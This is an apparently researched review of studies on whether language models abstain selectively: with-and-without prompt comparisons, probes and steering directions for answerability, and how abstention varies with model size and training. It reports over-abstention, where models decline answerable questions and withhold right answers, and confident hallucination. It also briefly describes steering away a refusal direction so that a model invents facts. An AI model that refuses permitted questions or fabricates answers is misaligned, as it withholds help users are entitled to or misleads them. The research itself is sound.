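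## Does a prompted "I don't know" reflect what the model knows?

A model prompted to abstain might decline half of its questions becauseit would have got those wrong, or it might decline half regardless of whether its answers would have been right. The abstention rate is the same in both cases, but "I don't know" reflects what the model knows only in the first.

To tell the two apart, researchers can ask every question twice, once without the instruction to abstain and once with it. They then work out what share of the formerly wrong answers turned into abstentions, and what share of the formerly right ones did. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

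| Without the instruction | Still answered with it | Turned into abstentions | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right answers | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| 40 wrong answers | 16 | 24 | 60% |

This prompt is selective because it withholds wrong answers at three times the rate of right ones. Accuracy on the questions the model still answers rises from 60% to 75% (48 of 64). A prompt that produced 36 abstentions at random would withhold about 36% of both right and wrong answers, leaving accuracy at about 60%.

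The comparison has to use shares because counts, like abstention precision, depend on the mix of questions. If the model got 90 of the 100 questions right and still withheld 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, 18 of its 24 abstentions would be needless, even though it would be as selective as before.

Some of the right answers that models withhold may be lucky guesses, as many probably were when Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option. Models also sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so a careful test would repeat the questions without the instruction to see how many answers change anyway.

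### What the test finds

To estimate the Refusal Index described earlier, Pan and colleagues ran this test in reverse order on 16 models, first allowing refusals and then requiring answers. The index is 1 if a model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals and errors are unrelated.

Five open models averaged 0.48 on facts from Wikipedia, well above chance but well short of perfect. The average fell to 0.32 when Pan and colleagues mixed in questions with a text that lacked the answer, and to 0.24 when the text gave conflicting information. Across the models tested on SimpleQA, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, so knowing many facts and recognising which ones are missing seem to be largely separate abilities.

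Other experiments give the two shares directly. The table includes the two models that Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after every abstention. The shares for GPT-4o are estimated from the totals in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, assuming that the model didn't switch between answers when it could abstain. The last column shows d′, the measure of judgement used earlier, calculated here for wrong and right answers. For example, a model that withholds half of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones has a d′ of 1.

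| Models and prompt | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 88% | 53% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, same instruction | 47% | 16% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, abstention option added to four answers | 63% | 53% | 0.3 |
| Nine open models, told they may leave the answer blank | 17% | 10% | 0.4 |

The last row comes from *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, a personal project that follows the with-and-without design exactly. It used 247 obscure questions from random Wikipedia pages, and a judge model sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and doubt. Wrong answers turned into doubt almost twice as often as right ones, a difference of 7.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.8). The difference was largest in a 405-billion-parameter Llama model and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The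 gpt-oss models showed no clear difference between wrong and right answers.

All four rows show some selectivity, so prompted abstentions aren't random. But the benefit is smaller than "twice as often" implies. The nine open models still gave about 83% of their wrong answers, and the answers they gave were little more reliable than before.

A prompt can also make a model decline so many questions that it hardly matters which ones it declines. When the prompt included the line offering "I abstain" as a reply, OLMo 3 7B, one of the models Moon tested, declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5. When it had to answer those 483, it got 32% of them right, so the prompt had suppressed about 155 right answers.

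### Watching whether the answer changes

A model's behaviour can reveal doubt that its reply doesn't express. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) put each multiple-choice question to four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters twice, first with four options and then with "I don't know" added at a random position. They kept an answer if the model picked it both times, and counted any change, even to another wrong answer, as an abstention.

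They used 100 questions from each of four collections, which gives 1,600 pairs of replies across the four models. The next table shows the totals of their published counts.

| What counts as an abstention | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a choice of "I don't know" | 21 of 644 (3%) | 11 of 956 (1%) | 0.4 |
| Any change of answer | 322 of 644 (50%) | 149 of 956 (16%) | 1.0 |

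The models almost never chose "I don't know", but when it was listed as an option, they changed half of their wrong answers. They were much less likely to change a right answer.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal measure the benefit by composite risk, the share of questions where the model either answers wrongly or abstains when it would have been right. Second Guess lowered this risk from 40.3% to 29.4% on average, and it helped most where the models were least accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the risk fell from 68% to 42%. For Qwen3 4B on everyday common-sense questions, which it already answered correctly 86% of the time, the risk didn't change.

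The method probably outperforms its closest competing method by more than the paper reports. In the competing method, the model checks its own answer and abstains if it rejects that answer. The published composite risk for the competing method, 32.6%, is identical to its error rate, so the figure seems to omit correct answers that the model rejected. The published accuracy figures imply a net loss of about 92 correct answers out of 1,600, which would raise the risk to about 38%.

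It is less clear that the "I don't know" option causes the changes. Inserting it also moves some of the other options to new letters, and small models can be sensitive to that. Inserting a meaningless fifth option, or only shuffling the original four, would show how much of the effect comes from the words "I don't know". If the effect stayed the same, Second Guess would still be useful as a test of whether an answer is stable, but not as a way of prompting for abstention.

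The method also can't catch an error the model makes consistently, and it missed half of the wrong answers. It needs a list of answers and two queries per question. The experiment didn't let the models reason before answering, and reasoning might have made both their right and wrong answers more stable.

### Reading answerability from inside the model

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something about a prompt from a model's activations, which are the numbers its layers produce as it processes the prompt. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, the activations contain that information, even if the model's reply doesn't.

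In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, an early study of this kind, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three instruction-tuned models a passage and a question that the passage might or might not answer. One prompt only asked for an answer, while the other added a hint with the reply to give if the question was unanswerable. They also trained a probe on 800 labelled examples, using last-layer activations from when the model generated the first token of its reply.

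The table shows F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions in three collections. The last row shows what a model would score by abstaining every time, calculated from the numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 11B, replies without the hint | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Flan-T5 11B, replies with the hint | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
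| Flan-T5 11B, probe without the hint | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| OPT-IML 30B, replies without the hint | 43.9 | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| OPT-IML 30B, replies with the hint | 85.4 | 85.3 | 54.1 |
| OPT-IML 30B, probe without the hint | 82.8 | 85.5 | 75.5 |
| Abstaining every time | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

Without the hint, Flan-T5 answered most of the unanswerable questions, although a probe could detect them from its activations. With the hint, its replies distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones about as well as the probe did. The hint barely changed the probe's scores for this model, so it seems to have changed how Flan-T5 used the information rather than how much of it the activations contained.

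Abstaining every time would score 81.6 on Natural Questions, so the models' scores there are less impressive than they look. The models did not abstain every time, however, since the hint lowered F1 on answerable questions by only 8.3% on average. Even with the hint, OPT-IML's replies scored 21 points below the probe on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its reply. Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether it affected the replies of another model, Flan-UL2, by erasing the part of the activations that separated answerable from unanswerable questions. The model's F1 score for detecting unanswerable SQuAD questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while exact matches on answerable questions fell only from 87.1% to 82.0%. The model had evidently been using some of the information the probe could detect.

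Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, repeated the exercise on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, instead of training a probe. The difference gave them a direction, and they scored each new question by how far its activations lay along it.

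This score identified 83.6% of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma. It did better than the models' own replies, even when the prompt told them to abstain on unanswerable questions. Part of its advantage may come from the cut-off, which Lavi and colleagues set using labelled questions, whereas a model's replies depend on its own cut-off. A direction taken from one dataset also worked on others, with recall falling by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a trained probe. The direction is therefore unlikely to depend only on quirks of one dataset.

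In all these tests, the model has to judge whether a passage contains the answer. It can do this by reading the passage, which is a different task from recognising a gap in its own memory.

### Is there one direction for abstaining?

Itai and colleagues looked for directions corresponding to three reasons to abstain, which were an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real person or work in a question with an invented one. For harmful requests, they replaced "pick a lock on a front door" with "draft a weekly meal plan".

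For each reason, they ran 64 matched pairs of prompts through Qwen3-4B and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. They averaged the activations over the prompts that called for abstention, did the same for the other prompts, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction. Directions from unmatched prompts had weaker effects, probably because they also captured differences in topic and style.

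Itai and colleagues then steered the model by adding or subtracting each direction while it processed new prompts. In some middle layers, adding a direction made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. Random directions of the same size had no systematic effect. In one example, the question was when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. The model confidently answered 1940 without steering, but asked which bill the user meant when the ambiguity direction was added.

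However, adding a steering direction also made the model abstain more on questions it should have answered. This happened for all three reasons for abstaining. In this respect, steering resembles a prompt that makes a model more cautious overall.

Steering with the direction for missing knowledge or the one for harmful requests changed abstention for both of those reasons and for ambiguity. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on questions about invented things but hardly affected refusals of harmful requests. When asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the model originally answered that it didn't recall such a character. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the harmful-request direction, it invented an actress. Developers who weaken safety refusals to stop a model from refusing too much could therefore also make it invent more facts.

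Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for identical to 0 for unrelated. At the layers where steering worked best, the similarity was 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests, 0.16 between those for missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between those for ambiguity and harmful requests. The similarity between random directions in this model differs from 0 by about 0.02, so the overlap is small but larger than chance would produce.

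Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap between refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for safety, from 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. They used 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt that calls for a knowledge refusal, one that calls for a safety refusal, and an answerable version of each. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

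The choice of prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered when they should. Their directions therefore come from comparing prompts the model refuses with prompts it answers, and could largely reflect the act of refusing. Itai and colleagues included questions that Qwen3-4B answered when it should have abstained, so their direction for missing knowledge may partly reflect whether a name is invented. Son and colleagues also report the layer where the two directions are most similar, while Itai and colleagues compared the layers where steering worked best. Applying both methods to the same model and prompts would show which of these differences matters.

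### How much does a prompt uncover?

When the answer should be in a text, a prompt can draw out most of the model's information about whether the answer is there, as the hint did for Flan-T5. When the model has to recall facts, a prompt draws out only part of the information the model has about whether it knows the answer. Second Guess identified many more wrong answers from changes in the models' choices than the same models did by choosing "I don't know".

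A model's activations can also contain information about whether a remembered answer is right that doesn't appear in its reply. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the researchers removed every question that Llama 3.2 3B had refused and trained a probe on its activations to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The probe beat the best prediction from the wording of the prompt by 21 percentage points on PopQA and 18 on TriviaQA. A separate signal predicted whether the model would refuse. In Qwen3, however, the probe seemed to detect mainly the decision to refuse.

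Moon's results are less clear. Moon compared the models' abstentions under a stated scoring rule with the answers the models had rated least likely to be right. For every 100 abstentions, the models withheld about seven more right answers than they would have by following those ratings. But this figure ranged from about one to 15, depending on how Moon treated answers that differed between prompts. For some models, the abstentions identified wrong answers better than the ratings did.

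Some wrong answers come partly from a model's weaker recognition that it can't answer, not only from a suppressed "I don't know". *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) interrupted reasoning models at several points and measured how ready they were to say "I don't know". They were less ready in the cases that ended in an invented answer than in those that ended in a correct abstention. An instruction to act on doubt may not fix this weaker recognition.

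Selective abstention may also reflect how hard questions are in general rather than what the particular model knows. Moon tested this on the OLMo 3 model trained to abstain. It chose which questions to answer no better than a copy trained on another model's record of success, so Moon concluded that it had learned general difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with its own record than with another model's, which suggests some knowledge of its own limits. The same comparison would work for prompted abstention. If other models' errors predict a model's abstentions as well as its own errors do, its "I don't know" mostly reflects general difficulty.

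## Do smaller models abstain less often than larger ones?

Sometimes they do, but there is no general rule. Findings disagree partly because "abstain less often" can mean abstaining on a smaller share of all questions or on a smaller share of the questions where the model should abstain. A smaller model can abstain less often than a larger one in one sense but not in the other.

### Two meanings of the claim

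Suppose that a small model would get 20 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and a large one 70. If each abstained on exactly the questions it would get wrong, the small model would abstain on 80 and the large one on 30. Suppose they actually abstain on 25 and 20. The small model abstains more often, but it avoids at most 25 of its 80 errors (31%), while the large one could avoid up to 20 of its 30 (67%).

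More generally, let q be the share of questions that a model would get right, w the share of its wrong answers that it withholds, and v the share of its right answers that it withholds. Then

abstention rate = w(1 − q) + vq

On questions that have answers, a small model should abstain more often than a large one simply because it knows less. For example, if the small model would get 80% of the questions wrong and the large one 30%, and both withhold half of their wrong answers and 5% of their right ones, the small model abstains on 41% of the questions and the large one on 18.5%. If the small model abstains only as often as the large one, it is probably withholding a smaller share of its wrong answers.

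Every model should abstain on all unanswerable questions, whatever it knows, so abstention recall on these questions is directly comparable across model sizes. The comparison also has to account for over-abstention.

### Evidence for the claim

The closest published statements are about how well models follow instructions. Madhusudhan and colleagues observed that the extreme abstain clause generally helped larger models, while the milder one often worked better for smaller or less capable ones. Hintsanen (2026) found in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* that a weaker model followed an abstention instruction less reliably than two stronger ones.

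Hintsanen put 100 questions from TruthfulQA to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, leaving the space for supporting text empty, and told the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62.

This test measures whether a model follows the instruction to abstain more than whether it recognizes that it doesn't know the answer. A model could answer many of the questions from memory because the answers are well known, but the test counted any answer as a hallucination because no text supported it. It also counted a reply as an abstention only if it began with the word "abstain", so a refusal in other words would have counted against the model.

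The test also can't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs to an older generation and OpenAI hasn't published the size of any of the three models. GPT-3.5 Turbo could even be larger than GPT-4o-mini. The only large and small models in the test from the same family are GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which did equally well.

In a companion test, the gap nearly disappeared. Hintsanen wrote 50 questions, ten of which could be answered from a supplied text. Models should have abstained on the other 40 because the text was missing, lacked the answer or contradicted itself, or because the prompt demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question. With the instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 38 of the 40, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also each abstained on one answerable question, and GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on none.

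Hintsanen also tested a gate, a program outside the model that blocks poorly supported replies. It scores each reply on three quantities between 0 and 1:

- A is the agreement among three replies to the same question.
- P is the similarity between the reply and the model's reply to a rephrased question.
- C is the share of the reply's content words that appear in the supplied text.

The gate blocks a reply if 1 − (A + P + C)/3 is above 0.55, that is, if A + P + C is below 1.35. On the 100 questions without a text, it blocked 98% to 100% of each model's replies. Hintsanen concludes that a gate provides a minimum level of abstention regardless of the model's capability.

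That result is less impressive because the text was empty, which always makes C zero. If the three replies also all disagree, A is one-third, and the gate blocks the reply even when P is 1. The gate did worse when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini usually picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, and the gate let through 70% of these replies. Using the gate and the instruction together caught all of them, with no needless abstentions beyond the one the instruction had already caused.

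SELECT, by Vasisht and colleagues, offers a better comparison, between two sizes of Gemma-2. When told to refuse questions about a banned topic, the 2-billion-parameter version refused 25% of them and the 9-billion version refused 90%. For combined topics, such as books about people, the rates were 31% and 77%. This is the strongest evidence within one family that smaller models abstain less often, but it comes from only two models. Recognising a banned topic is also much easier than recognising a gap in one's own knowledge.

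### Recall can level off while judgement improves

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* compares more model sizes, and its questions do require the model to notice that something is missing. The model has to answer questions about a home using a recording from a robot's camera. In one example, a user asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, but the robot hasn't been in the bathroom. Other questions refer to one of several identical cabinets, depend on taste, require opening a box, or ask about an object that isn't there. The researchers paired 1,636 such questions with the same number of answerable ones.

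They conclude that larger models abstain better within a family but not across families. In the Qwen3-VL family, recall rose with model size up to 8 billion parameters, then dipped. The table shows the instruction-tuned versions. The last three columns can be calculated from the published recall and precision because half of the questions are answerable.

| Parameters | Abstention on unanswerable questions (recall) | Abstention on answerable questions | Abstention rate | d′ |
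|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 23.6% | 11.9% | 17.7% | 0.5 |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 6.7% | 17.3% | 0.9 |
| 8 billion | 33.9% | 7.5% | 20.7% | 1.0 |
| 32 billion | 31.3% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 1.2 |

The largest model abstained about as often as the smallest, so the claim that smaller models abstain less often fails here for the overall abstention rate, though it mostly holds for recall. The clearest trend is in d′, the measure of judgement used throughout. It rose with each increase in model size, as the larger models abstained on the right questions more often.

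Size explained much less when comparing models from different families. In the main comparison, Qwen3-VL 4B had a recall of 27.3%, higher than GPT-5 (22.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 42.8%, and people reached 91.2%. The test defined abstention narrowly, so models that hedge before giving a likely answer scored worse than they would have under a broader definition.

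Changing the prompt affected abstention far more than changing the model's size. Telling Qwen2.5-VL 7B that a question might require abstention raised its recall from 28.6% to 75.9%, but it also raised abstention on answerable questions from about 9% to 58%, and d′ fell from 0.8 to 0.5. A longer prompt listing the five reasons for abstaining gave 61.9% recall and about the same d′. In a separate test with a robot that explored the home before replying, the longer prompt led to abstention on practically every question, answerable or not.

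### Evidence against the claim

An early and well-known result suggests that smaller models abstain more often than larger ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from several families, including OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's LLaMA. The early models often avoided questions, while models that were larger and had more training to follow instructions more often gave plausible wrong answers. Because the models differed in both size and training, the result can't be attributed to size alone. An evasive reply from an early model also isn't necessarily an admission of ignorance, since a base model may just fail to address the question.

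Newer factual tests give models explicit permission to abstain. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult questions in law, health, business, software and other fields. They instructed the models to say clearly when they didn't know an answer, because that is better than giving a wrong one. They also asked for "JUST the answer (no explanation)". A similar request for short replies sharply reduced abstention in Moon's experiments, so this one may have prevented some abstentions.

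They report a hallucination rate, which has an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. Among models with published sizes, larger ones were clearly more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

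The pattern appears in both Anthropic's and Alibaba's models. Anthropic's small models are called Haiku and its large ones Opus. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports results for the 4-billion-parameter version, and a separate Artificial Analysis report (2026) covers the 397-billion-parameter version. Some of the shares below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
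|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (small) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (large) | 36% | 31% | 33% | about 49% |
| Qwen3.5 4B (small) | 13% | 70% | 17% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 397B (large) | 30% | 62% | 8% | 88% |

In both pairs, the smaller model seems to have abstained more often. Since a model that knows less would be expected to abstain more, this contradicts only the claim about overall abstention rates. It doesn't settle the claim about catching errors, because some of the abstentions may have replaced right answers.

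Jackson and colleagues mention that one model declined 58% of the questions and no other declined more than 35%. Only Haiku's figures fit the 58%. Haiku was fully right on 16 of every 42 questions it attempted, or 38%. If it would have been equally accurate on the questions it declined, every 58 abstentions withheld 22 right answers and prevented 36 errors. This overestimates its accuracy if it declined the harder questions. On this rough estimate, abstaining prevented 36 of Haiku's 58 errors, or 62%. Opus can't have prevented more than about 51% of its errors, even if every one of its abstentions prevented an error.

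The small model therefore probably did better under both meanings of the claim. The pair isn't a perfect test of size, because Haiku 4.5 is also from a later generation than Opus 4.1. The two Qwen models are from the same generation, but neither abstained much, and the difference between them is small given that one is a hundred times the size of the other.

The hallucination rate doesn't give small models an automatic advantage either. Suppose two models would get 20% and 70% right if they answered every question, but each abstains on a random half. The first gets 10% of all questions right and 40% wrong, so its hallucination rate is 40/90, or 44%. The second gets 35% right and 15% wrong, for a rate of 15/65, or 23%. When both models abstain at random and equally often, the one that knows more has the lower rate.

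In the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed at 8% by LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answered 12% of the questions wrongly, or about 57% of those it didn't get right.

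An operator would still prefer Claude Fable for most purposes, because it can answer far more questions correctly. LFM3 gave wrong answers to at most 8% of all questions, but a model could achieve that by declining to answer nearly all of them. That would be the right policy for a model that can answer almost none correctly. A low hallucination rate in a tiny model shows that small models can abstain, but it isn't evidence that they judge well when to do so.

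### The size results side by side

In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues found that average recall hardly changed across the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as an answer option to true/false logic problems, larger instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models abstained less than smaller ones, while larger base models abstained more.

In the table, "caught or partial" is 100% minus the hallucination rate. It counts abstentions and partly right answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The figures are listed from the smaller model to the larger.

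| Source | Models | Instruction to abstain | Task | Measure | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hintsanen | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Yes | Questions without a text | Recall | None: 100%, 100% |
| Vasisht and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B, 9B | Yes | Banned topics | Recall | Rises: 25%, 90% |
| Vasisht and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B, 9B | Yes, with reasoned examples | Banned topics | Recall | Falls slightly: 99%, 96% |
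| *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* | Qwen3-VL 2B to 32B | None | Open-ended questions about a home | Recall | Mostly rises: 24%, 28%, 34%, 31% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B to 405B | None | 20 mixed datasets | Recall | Almost none |
| Ling and colleagues | Gemma 4, instruction-tuned | "Unknown" as an option | True/false logic, all answerable | Abstention rate | Falls |
| Ling and colleagues | Gemma 4, base | "Unknown" as an option | True/false logic, all answerable | Abstention rate | Rises |
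| Jackson and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 4.1 Opus | Permission | Open-ended facts | Caught or partial | Falls: 74%, about 51% |
| Artificial Analysis and its report on the larger model | Qwen3.5 4B, 397B | Permission | Open-ended facts | Caught or partial | Falls: 20%, 12% |

Several of these results are compatible because they measure different things. The abstention rate falls with size in the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models, but those problems all have a definite answer, so the larger models may abstain less simply because they solve more of them. Recall rises with size in Qwen3-VL, where it was measured on questions that nobody could answer from the recording.

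Averaging over different kinds of question could also make size appear irrelevant even if it mattered for each kind, because the trends could run in opposite directions. In AbstentionBench, models with higher accuracy tended to have higher recall on school maths problems with missing information, but lower recall on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. This is possibly because a better-informed model is more likely to notice a gap in a maths problem, but also more likely to remember an outdated answer and give it.

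### Recognising ignorance and following the instruction

Prompted abstention may take two abilities, which could reconcile the results. The model has to recognise that it can't or shouldn't answer, and it has to follow the instruction to abstain. A larger model could be better at either.

If small models mainly have trouble following the instruction, the gap should be widest when the reason to abstain is obvious and the model gets only a plain instruction. It should shrink when something else makes the model abstain. Gemma-2 fits this well, since its 2-billion-parameter version could abstain but rarely did with the instruction alone. The 65-point gap between it and the 9-billion version under the plain instruction vanished with reasoned examples. With activation steering, the smaller version abstained on 82% of the questions about the banned topic and the larger on 80%. With fine-tuning on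 sample replies, the rates were 86% and 90%. When training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies followed the fine-tuning, the smaller version abstained more often than the larger, at 74% compared with 49%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's results may have a similar cause. It followed the instruction almost perfectly on the 40 unanswerable questions in the smaller test, but not on the TruthfulQA questions, many of which suggest a familiar answer. It may have trouble abstaining when an answer comes readily, although the two sets differ in other ways and 40 questions is a small sample.

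If small models are also worse at recognising when to abstain, making them abstain more won't improve their judgement much. The Gemma-2 results are also consistent with this. When given examples, the smaller version refused most of the questions it was supposed to answer, and its d′ stayed well below the larger version's. Qwen3-VL provides further evidence, since its d′ rose steadily with model size even without any instruction to follow.

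But the two abilities can't explain the results from AA-Omniscience. Claude 4.1 Opus should be at least as good as Claude 4.5 Haiku at understanding a sentence that permits it to abstain. Even if Haiku was somewhat better at recognising its gaps, the large difference in how often the two abstained suggests a difference in willingness to abstain. Qwen3.5 397B can surely follow the same sentence, yet it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on most of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

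A third factor is therefore needed, the model's readiness to abstain. A capable model can understand the instruction and still answer when it is uncertain, while a small one can abstain when it is only slightly uncertain. Llama 3 8B answered almost nothing once Zong and colleagues let it say "I don't know". It abstained so readily that its judgement about when to abstain hardly mattered.

Partial knowledge might also lead larger models to answer wrongly. A larger model may have learned a person's profession, country and colleagues and combine them into a confident mistake, while a small model that hasn't learned the name has little to base an answer on. This would fit the outdated answers in AbstentionBench, but none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would compare each model's errors on completely unfamiliar names with its errors on partly familiar ones.

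### Does training matter more than size?

Differences in how readily models abstain most likely come from training, which often has a larger effect than size. The reasoning versions of Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had abstention recall 28 and 20 points lower than the models they came from, with the same number of parameters. Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters within Llama 3.1 made almost no difference on the same benchmark.

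Each size of Qwen3-VL has an ordinary version and a "thinking" version trained to reason at length, so the two can be compared directly. The d′ values are again calculated from recall and precision.

| Parameters | Recall, ordinary → thinking | d′, ordinary → thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 23.6% → 25.6% | 0.5 → 0.7 |
| 4 billion | 27.9% → 27.1% | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| 8 billion | 33.9% → 27.0% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
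| 32 billion | 31.3% → 21.7% | 1.2 → 1.3 |

At the two larger sizes, the thinking version had much lower recall but about the same judgement. It abstained less often on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Judgement improved with size in both versions. In this family, size mainly affected how well the models chose when to abstain, while training for long reasoning mainly made the larger models abstain less often.

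Other kinds of training can raise recall. In the Tülu 3 models, Kirichenko and colleagues found that training on sample replies and then on human preferences raised recall in most situations. Recall fell when the accompanying text lacked a needed detail, with a sharp drop in the first stage. They suggest that the training data contained too few examples of this kind. The training had similar effects on the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

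Comparisons between companies point in the same direction. In the first AA-Omniscience test, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Claude 4.1 Opus had similar accuracy (39% and 36%) but hallucination rates of 81% and about 49%. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that Llama 3.1 405B scored above larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Across generations of Qwen, accuracy rose from 22% in the version with 235 billion parameters to 30% in the one with 397 billion, but the hallucination rate only fell from 90% to 88%, so the larger model was barely more likely to abstain on questions it could not answer correctly.

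Gemma-2 is the main exception. Under a plain instruction, its two sizes differed by more than most of the training effects described here. Size can matter a great deal when the smaller model barely follows the instruction. Models in the same family can also differ in more than size, because developers may train a small model on different data or teach it to imitate a larger one. To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train several sizes on the same data with the same method, then test them with and without an abstention instruction and ask for a best guess after each abstention.
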